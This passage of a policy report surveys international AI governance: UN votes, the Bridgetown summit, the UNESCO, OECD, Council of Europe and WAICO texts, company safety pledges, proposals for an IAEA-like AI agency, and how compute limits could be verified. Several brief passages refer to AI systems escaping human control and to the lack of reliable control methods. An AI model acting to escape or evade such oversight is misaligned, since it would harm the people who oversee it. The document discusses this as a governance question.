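The procedural complaint matters because Resolution 79/325 was a compromise that took months to negotiate and required concessions from every group. A majority that adopts a second text on the same two bodies a year later can emphasise the parts it prefers, such as technology transfer, and quote that text when the negotiations on "common understandings" begin. European governments may also have been unwilling to give Russia a diplomatic success while it is at war with Ukraine.

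Russia replied that the draft did not create duplicate processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that the states in favour wanted to build their digital future without a few countries and corporations dictating to them. He also said that Western governments were using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology. His first point helps explain the 79 votes. A government with no AI industry gives up nothing by supporting such a text, whoever wrote it. Cuba argued that developing countries need a real part in making AI and setting its rules, a position the G77 has held throughout.

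Two other countries' explanations show that the division is not simply between rich and poor. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given to the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. The resolution does little to solve this problem. Every state has a right to attend the New York meeting, but a delegation has to pay for flights and hotels and needs someone who understands the subject.

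Abstentions do not count towards a majority in the Assembly, so Russia won with 79 of the 136 votes cast, or 58%. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December, and a simple majority will normally be enough there too. Adoption would not change the panel's mandate or bind any state. The vote may still make it harder for the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to find wording that everyone accepts, because governments have now publicly taken sides over a fairly mild text.

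### Bridgetown and the Security Council

AI has moved quickly up the diplomatic agenda. In September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about it in the General Assembly's yearly debate, more than spoke about climate change or human rights. Only five had mentioned it four years earlier (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly concludes general debate*, 2026). On 23 November, Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It drew more than 250 participants from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and campaign groups (Tan, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026).

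At the end of the summit, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent and credible oversight. He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious accidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another's (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Airlines and aviation regulators have shared such information for decades.

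Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic amount of computing power. The summit's closing statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. It therefore addresses the concerns of countries that fear powerful AI as well as those that fear being left without it, much as the early nuclear energy bargain combined inspection with access to reactors.

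A Secretary-General can call for a framework but cannot open negotiations on one. The General Assembly could do so by majority vote, or governments could use the New York Dialogue and the review of the Compact to draft common principles. Guterres will not be there to press them, since he leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The timetable makes soft law the likely result. Even the ozone negotiators, who had a far narrower problem and American support, needed two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention to the first binding limits in Montreal. Principles on testing and incident reports could be ready sooner, but "independent oversight" would require a body with access to the companies' models, which the companies or their governments would have to grant.

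The Security Council took up AI the next day, the same day as the Second Committee's vote. Frederick Humphries of Microsoft told its members that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack is now under 24 hours, EconoTimes reported. The Council had first met on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, when Russia's delegate questioned whether the subject belonged there. The United States, which now opposes a UN role in AI, chaired another meeting in December 2024. South Korea organised an open debate over several days in September 2025, according to the United Nations' *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025).

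These debates draw attention to AI's dangers, but they do not oblige anyone to act. The Security Council could go further and, for instance, order all states to keep the most dangerous AI systems away from armed groups, as it did for weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540. The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models, could each veto such a resolution. They accepted Resolution 1540 in 2004 because a terrorist with a nuclear weapon would have threatened them both and the resolution did not restrict their own arsenals. A resolution on AI would probably have to meet the same two conditions, so it would be more likely to restrict criminals and armed groups than the companies that build frontier models.

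## AI rules from UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe and WAICO

The UN's panel and dialogue cannot make rules for AI, but other international organisations began writing them some years earlier. Most of these rules are soft law, though the main exception is a Council of Europe treaty. In July 2026 China added a new organisation, WAICO. Companies have also made their own promises at a series of summits.

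| Text or body | Who has accepted it | Legal force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | All 193 members at the time | Soft law | Governments report on themselves |
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | 47 adherents in 2024, including the EU | Soft law | OECD staff track national policies |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | 20 organisations in the first round | Voluntary | Nobody verifies the answers |
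| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Binding treaty | States report to a conference of the parties |
| WAICO, 2026 | 38 founding members | Treaty that sets up an organisation | No rules to check yet |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Voluntary | Outsiders read what the companies publish |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

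### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's members, including China and Russia, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The United States, which had left UNESCO in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

A UNESCO recommendation requires each government to put the text before its competent national authorities within a year and to report from time to time on what it has done, but it does not require the government to change any law.

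Parts of UNESCO's text are quite strict. Under the text, governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, or leave life-and-death decisions to a machine. China endorsed the text and still runs one of the world's largest networks of AI-assisted cameras. UNESCO has no procedure for deciding whether that counts as mass surveillance.

The readiness assessment, a tool UNESCO built to help governments apply the text, has had more visible effects. Local researchers complete a long questionnaire about the country's laws, society, economy, research and technical infrastructure, and publish a report with recommendations. UNESCO does not rank the results. More than 60 countries had started an assessment by 2025.

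Chile was the first country to finish UNESCO's AI readiness assessment. Its government then revised the national AI policy and in May 2024 sent an AI bill to Congress, which UNESCO counts as a result of the assessment. But the bill sorts AI systems by risk in much the same way as the EU's AI Act, so the assessment may have influenced the bill's timing more than its content.

### How an OECD definition became law

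The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Five concern the people who build and use AI, and cover matters such as transparency and accountability. The other five are recommendations to governments. A month later, the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

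The principles are so general that a government would find it hard to break them. The accompanying definition of an AI system has mattered more. It covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Because the system must infer, the definition includes a program that has learned from old tax returns which new ones to audit, but not a spreadsheet that applies tax rates an accountant has typed in.

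OECD members revised their definition of an AI system in November 2023. The 2019 version had covered only systems with "human-defined objectives". The new one dropped that condition and added "content" to the list of outputs, so that it clearly included chatbots and image generators. Members then revised the OECD's AI principles in May 2024.

Meanwhile, the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft had defined AI by a list of programming techniques, which critics complained covered ordinary statistics. Lawmakers replaced this definition with one very close to the OECD's. The OECD's non-binding wording therefore now helps determine which companies risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. The Council of Europe's convention and a 2024 California law define AI in similar words.

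This is the clearest case of soft law on AI becoming binding law, but its importance is limited because a definition settles which systems a law covers, not what their owners must do. The EU would also have passed an AI Act without the OECD.

### The Hiroshima reports

In 2023 the G7 governments, under Japan's presidency, wrote a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, as part of what they called the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire based on the code. Companies describe how they look for risks, test their models, protect them from theft and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

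Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta and xAI did not file reports. The common questions make it easier to compare what companies claim to do, but they don't help readers check whether the companies do it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

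The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states, and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The organisation describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members helped write it.

A state party must make sure that its public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must assess risks before and during use, tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and give people a way to complain if an AI system has seriously affected their rights. It must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the convention does not name any.

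Each state declares how it will deal with private companies. It can apply the convention's obligations to them directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". If a bank uses AI to reject loan applications, the first option gives its customers the convention's safeguards, while under the second a government might argue that its existing consumer law is enough. The choice was a compromise between the United States, which had pressed for leaving companies out altogether, and the EU, which wanted them included.

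States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet in use, and therefore much of what happens inside an AI company before a release.

The convention has no inspectors and no court of its own. Each party must report to the other parties within two years of joining and have a national body that oversees compliance. People in the Council of Europe's member states can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights, but only under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

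Ten parties signed on the first day, including the EU, Britain and the United States. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It had not met this condition by the end of 2025. The convention would change fairly little in practice for EU countries, which already have the AI Act. It would add most in countries without an AI law, if they joined and applied it to companies.

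### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), no country had formally announced its membership before then.

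WAICO's founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed together on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The August list of 37 members did not include India, Nigeria or any EU country.

SESEC, a European standards project in China, summarises the agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join WAICO, and the Council can admit observers and create working groups. WAICO's three priorities are to train people and widen access to AI in developing countries, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the UN's work. In *World Artificial Intelligence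 Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions.

It is much less clear how WAICO's members will vote and who will pay for it. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the researcher Veronika Blablová said in August that little was known about how WAICO functioned or was funded. Voting and funding are connected because, even if each member has one vote and the others can outvote China, a government that pays most of the budget can get its way without many votes.

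The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify and that the number of founding members had reached 38, Xinhua reported. He also spoke of getting the organisation into operation, so it is not yet doing much. Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, presented the quick ratification as evidence of China's commitment and complained that developing countries were badly under-represented in AI governance.

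### A service or a rival centre

President Xi Jinping described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres, who attended the launch, called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said. *China's WAICO Initiative*, published by the Turkish research centre ANKASAM, suggests that WAICO could develop from one-way help into a multilateral platform as more countries join.

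So far China, not WAICO, has made the concrete offers. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centres with groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Split among the G77's more than 130 members, the training places come to seven or eight a year for each country. Access to China's cheap, downloadable AI models may be worth more to them, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to set rules would win little support without such models. But it notes a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba and other companies restricting foreign downloads. Such restrictions would remove much of WAICO's appeal.

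Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 sees WAICO as a parallel institution for spreading China's approach to AI, in which governments control information and human rights law has little influence. He thinks it can train officials, coordinate research and build networks without replacing any existing body, and that its members can then promote Chinese ideas in more influential forums. Barnett and Finnemore described much the same process at the World Bank.

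In a less dramatic interpretation, also in the CEIAS collection, Blablová suggests that WAICO mostly groups together projects that China was already running with individual countries. She thinks it may help China more by giving it reliable supporters at the UN and openings for its AI companies than by producing rules.

The members do not seem to form a closed bloc. Serbia and Brazil also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which is part of the OECD. Kenya helped to found an international network of AI safety institutes with the United States and Britain, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's convention. These governments seem to take what each organisation offers, which suggests that they have not chosen a side. This is consistent with Caster's argument, which depends on members being active elsewhere.

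SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members as of August cover nearly half of the world's land and people. UN population figures suggest that they have about 40% of the world's people, more than two fifths of whom live in China. Because China is so large and most of the other members have little AI industry of their own, WAICO would probably adopt Chinese standards even if every member had an equal vote.

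### Summits and promises

Britain held the first AI summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Later summits covered a wider range of subjects and dropped "safety" from their names. The AI Action Summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. In Paris, about sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

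Companies made the most specific promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below them.

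Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published anything of this kind before the Seoul summit. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had. The summit and its deadline very likely led some of them to publish sooner. But the companies set their own thresholds and can change them.

The companies also decide for themselves whether they have met their commitments. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model about three weeks before it published any safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

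Some of these promises have since become law. In September 2025 California passed an act that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a commitment to write a similar document. Lawmakers may have taken the idea from companies' own early frameworks rather than the Seoul summit, but the summit had helped make such frameworks normal practice by the time they voted.

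In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Almost five times as many countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier. The alerts could be useful if the ten companies send them, because no international system for reporting AI incidents works like aviation's yet.

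### The argument over overlapping bodies

Researchers led by Geith found more than a hundred institutions involved in AI governance in 2025, many of them in Europe and often doing similar work (cited in Guey, Bougault and colleagues, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, 2026). The number keeps growing. In February 2026, the members of the Digital Cooperation Organization, based in Riyadh, decided to start negotiating their own AI treaty (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus positioned as EU gateway at DCO general assembly in Kuwait*, 2026).

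One advantage of having many bodies is speed. The OECD's members changed their definition in time for the EU to use it because they were few and broadly agreed. A single organisation for every question about AI might have stalled, as the talks on autonomous weapons did. Separate bodies can also try different approaches, as Cihon and colleagues argued in 2020, though they warned of drawbacks too. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), which draws on 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, recommends agreements on specific areas of AI instead of one broad set of principles. The Montreal Protocol, with its short list of chemicals, is a good precedent for this.

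The usual objection is forum-shopping, in which a government takes its case to the body most likely to agree. Whether this weakens the rules depends on who does it and why. Caster's example is China, which he says favours the government-controlled parts of the UN's digital work over the Internet Governance Forum. Austria also changed forums when it took autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, but it wanted stricter rules.

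Small governments have the most difficulty keeping up with so many separate bodies. In July 2026, an official who wanted to follow both the UN's dialogue and the founding of WAICO had to be in Geneva on the 7th and in Shanghai on the 16th. Large countries and companies can send someone to every meeting. Governments sometimes merge bodies to save effort, as in 2024, when they brought the Global Partnership on AI into the OECD.

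If all these organisations wanted roughly the same thing, the overlap would mainly waste time. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to measure how far they differ. They scored fifteen AI institutions and texts by how much each emphasises certain principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

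The planned WAICO scored +2, UNESCO's recommendation +1, the OECD principles −1, the Council of Europe's convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2. Guey and colleagues conclude that AI governance is gaining a second centre, organised around sovereignty and development.

The formula favours positive scores because it adds three principles and subtracts only two. A text that stressed all five as much as possible would score 3 − 2 = +1, the same as UNESCO, so a positive score alone does not show that a text neglects rights or safety. The team also scored WAICO from China's proposals, before anyone had signed the agreement. Still, the 3.5-point difference between WAICO and the Council of Europe is too large for the formula alone to explain. Judging at least by their wording, the two organisations have different aims.

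WAICO and the Western bodies could coexist for years without much conflict, since a country can train engineers in Shanghai and also protect loan applicants under a European treaty. Conflict is more likely over technical standards. If WAICO and the Western bodies recognised different safety tests, a company might have to test the same model twice, or sell it in only one group of countries.

There are also subjects that none of these organisations covers well, such as military AI. AI companies' internal use of unreleased models also falls largely outside the international texts, except where a company volunteers information. The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, but only if a company puts the model on the EU market.

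## Proposals for an international AI agency

No international organisation can inspect an AI company's computers or order it to stop training a model. Proposals for an organisation with these powers are several years old. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggested an International AI Organization that would start as a forum for governments and take on regulatory powers as support grew.

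The idea has since moved from academic papers into politics. In September 2026, a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A day later, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed dangers such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before and must now do the same for AI. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü led the OPCW when it won the Nobel Peace Prize.

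### The main designs

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This authority could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict their release. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the proposal before governments made it law. Projects below the threshold would need no licence, and the proposal placed all the systems of the time, including OpenAI's, below it.

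*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a second design, in which an international body would certify countries, just as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments rather than airlines. National regulators would oversee companies, and the international body would check the regulators. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. To be certified, a country would have to write these bans into law, so it would risk its certificate by breaking them.

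The import ban looks like the weak part. The ozone negotiators gave up a similar ban on goods made with CFCs, and AI is coming to be used to design or make far more products than CFCs were. A ban on selling chips would be easier to apply, because few companies make them.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) first identifies the tasks that need doing, then divides them among four possible bodies.

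| Body | Job | Existing model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on benefits and risks | IPCC | Little research to assess, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, IAEA | Standards may lag behind the technology, and states need a reason to join |
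| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | The same systems can be misused |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out joint research on making AI safe | CERN | Companies may refuse access to their models |

The UN's scientific panel now does much of the first job. The fourth is one version of a "CERN for AI", which the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested in 2017. Ho and colleagues intended it for safety research, but worried that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they were most useful. A more ambitious version would build frontier models itself. OpenAI's leaders also mentioned this, as a project that governments could set up and existing efforts would join. It would resemble the Atomic Development Authority of 1946 more than CERN, because a laboratory with the world's most capable AI would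 have many secrets, and its member governments would have to trust each other with them.

The most drastic proposals would stop frontier training altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is an American nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations (single calculations, such as additions). Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, and it might last for decades. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train a new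 one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, whose training used about four times the limit.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body was more cautious. It considered an agency in its 2024 report but did not recommend one yet. Its members preferred lighter bodies, such as the panel and the dialogue, that governments could set up quickly. They thought an institution with verification and enforcement powers might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated, for example if developers were about to build systems that nobody could control. They also acknowledged that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to appear.

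The UN panel later found that no reliable method exists for controlling highly autonomous systems. This comes close to meeting the advisers' condition, though the panel was describing a gap in knowledge, not a particular system about to escape control.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, proposes a system centred on the UN. It argues that governance is fragmented and that export controls leave less room for cooperation. Many Chinese companies and institutes contributed to the report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who co-led the work, also helped to write the 2023 certification proposal, so support for a global system does not divide neatly between China and the West.

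### What inspectors would check

Most of these designs rely on computing power, because developers need a lot of it and it takes up space. Suppose that an agency limits training runs to 10^26 operations, the figure that California's 2025 law uses to define a frontier model. Assume also that one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and that a run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Then

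chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per second × seconds)

This gives 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6), or about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying an AI treaty and concludes that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. The 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

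Four of the eight proposals name a limit above which training would be banned. Scher and colleagues chose the lowest limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose one ten times as high, while Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre chose one a thousand times as high as the lowest.

| Limit on a training run | Proposed by | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | Scher and colleagues | 320 | 0.45 MW |
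| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10^26 | Example above | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 320,000 | 450 MW |

Satellites alone could not enforce the two lower limits. Scher and colleagues would therefore require monitoring wherever anyone keeps chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and medium-sized firms.

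Under Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, an agency would track new chips, find those already sold, and make sure that known chips were used according to the rules.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. Three firms supply the specialised memory the chips need. Inspectors at a handful of factories could register every chip and follow it to its destination.

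Finding the chips already sold is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites that public sources can confirm, accounts for 15% of the total. Governments joining a treaty would have to declare the rest, and inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use and whistleblower reports.

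Inspectors in a data centre could count the chips, but they would learn less from the count than they would in a nuclear store. If all the plutonium is still in its containers, nobody has made a bomb from it, whereas a chip can be used for a forbidden training run without leaving its rack. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips had been used for. They could measure the power the chips used and the data passing between them, or repeat part of the declared work to see whether they got the same result. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need constant physical access.

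Engineers hope to build some of these checks into the chips, which would reduce visits and the risk to trade secrets. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough for a treaty, including on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a company trained. Until these tools are good enough, an agency unsure about a site could insist on switching it off, which would work but would meet resistance from a company with paying customers.

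If the agency also licensed models, as OpenAI's leaders wanted, it would have to judge what a model could do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper on strains in AI governance, identifies this as the main difference from nuclear inspection. An IAEA inspector can measure uranium without being able to build a bomb, but the paper argues that an inspector of AI capabilities has to be about as capable as the system under test. The agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff, or use other AI systems and check their reliability too.

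### How long a computing limit would work

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues put the fall at a factor of three a year, and Ho and colleagues cite a similar rate of ten every two years. At a factor of three, the number of chips in the example becomes

chips needed after t years = 32,000 ÷ 3^t

After two years, a developer could match the original model with about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts, and after four years with 400 chips and less than 1 megawatt. Even if chips did not improve, after about sixteen months the site would drop below 10 megawatts, the least that satellites can reliably spot. The agency would have to keep lowering its limit and would end up inspecting thousands of ordinary businesses.

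This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. They admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop dangerous training from eventually becoming possible on home computers. They think the restrictions would be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But other governments might struggle to tell whether those people were working on forbidden methods. The improvements also come unevenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computing.

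A limit that works for only a few years could still be useful. The first model with a new ability usually needs far more computing power than later copies of it, so inspectors who watched only the largest sites would probably have advance warning of it. Governments would then have a year or two to prepare before many others could build the same thing.

Three other developments make a large building a less reliable sign of a dangerous model. First, developers can divide a training run among several sites. A limit on total operations would still apply, but inspectors would have to add up the work done at each site, perhaps in different countries. A register of chips would help more with this than satellites would.

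Models also gain abilities after their main training, when developers train them further on particular tasks or let them do more computing before they answer. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training. They warn that if a model could already cause a catastrophe when used, governments would have to control how people used it, which would be much more intrusive than monitoring a few training runs.

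A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original. Stolen plutonium, by contrast, leaves a shortfall that inventory records may reveal. Nobody can recall a model once a company has published it for download. An international agency could therefore have the most influence over models that have not yet been built. It could also set security rules for companies that do not publish their models.

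### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, and most of those also stress its limits.

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology holds best for their scarce materials. Advanced chips come from fewer suppliers than uranium, which about fifteen countries mine. But chips leave no radioactive dust for inspectors to collect, and companies have already sold millions of them. Each generation of chips is also more powerful than the last, while the energy available from a kilogram of uranium-235 stays the same.

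Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both need large facilities, at least for now. The largest AI data centres are easier to see than an enrichment plant like the one Iran hid at Natanz. But unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen threefold every year.

Critics usually begin by noting that governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas companies build nearly all the notable AI models. Private ownership may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because an AI agency could work like the OPCW, which inspects private chemical plants, with each country's government responsible for letting the inspectors in. A stronger concern is that inspectors would most want to see an AI company's methods and model, which are also its most valuable secrets.

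AI has caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and experts disagree about whether it will. But even in the nuclear case, shared fear was not enough to produce an agreement, and the Baruch Plan failed within eighteen months of the bombing. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. On that reading, Washington and Beijing would have to see a common interest in restraint before they agreed to a treaty, whatever the public feared.

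Peaceful and military uses are hard to separate in both nuclear technology and AI, but nuclear inspectors can at least measure how enriched uranium is. An AI model that finds security holes for a hospital to fix can find the same holes for an attacker. The closest equivalent to an enrichment level is the number of operations used to train a model, which indicates only roughly what the model can do.

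Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it shows which arrangements are unlikely to work for AI. Copying the IAEA closely would be a mistake, but the idea of controlling a scarce input seems worth keeping. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the founders of an AI agency would still have to specify what its inspectors certify, what leads to closer scrutiny, and how the response escalates.

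### Objections to an agency

The most immediate problem is that the great powers show no sign of joining. The United States even voted against appointing the members of a UN panel that can only write reports. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but say it could appear if leaders came to believe there was even a 10% chance of extinction. They propose starting with small steps such as exchanging information.

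Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have backed the idea without saying how it would work.

Ho and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of countries could begin and others could join later. This worked for the Montreal Protocol, but its founders included the largest producer of the chemicals it controlled. A club without the United States and China, which have most of the world's computing power for AI, would have little to inspect or to withhold from outsiders. Members could also leave, as North Korea left the NPT. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that permanent members of the Security Council, which include the United States and China, can protect themselves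 and their allies from sanctions.

Other critics fear that an agency would preserve the lead of those already ahead. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan, as did India about the NPT. If large training runs were banned, the companies that already had the best models could keep selling them while nobody else was allowed to catch up. Safety rules can have the same effect if only the largest firms can afford to follow them, which is a reason to be wary when those firms propose the rules.

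Scher and colleagues argue that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty, because American companies could no longer move ahead. Most proposals also offer something in return, as Atoms for Peace did. The Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems, and Trager and colleagues want their organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI technology. How much these bodies could share depends on which systems are safe, and the most useful ones may be the most dangerous.

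An agency might also be too slow. ICAO usually needs two years to adopt a standard, and in that time the computing needed for a given ability falls about ninefold. Ho and colleagues think small groups of states with frontier companies could deal with urgent risks first, and faster expert bodies could help write the standards. Speed matters less for some tasks. A register of chips, for example, does not need new rules each time a company releases a model, and governments could start one before they agreed on any limit.

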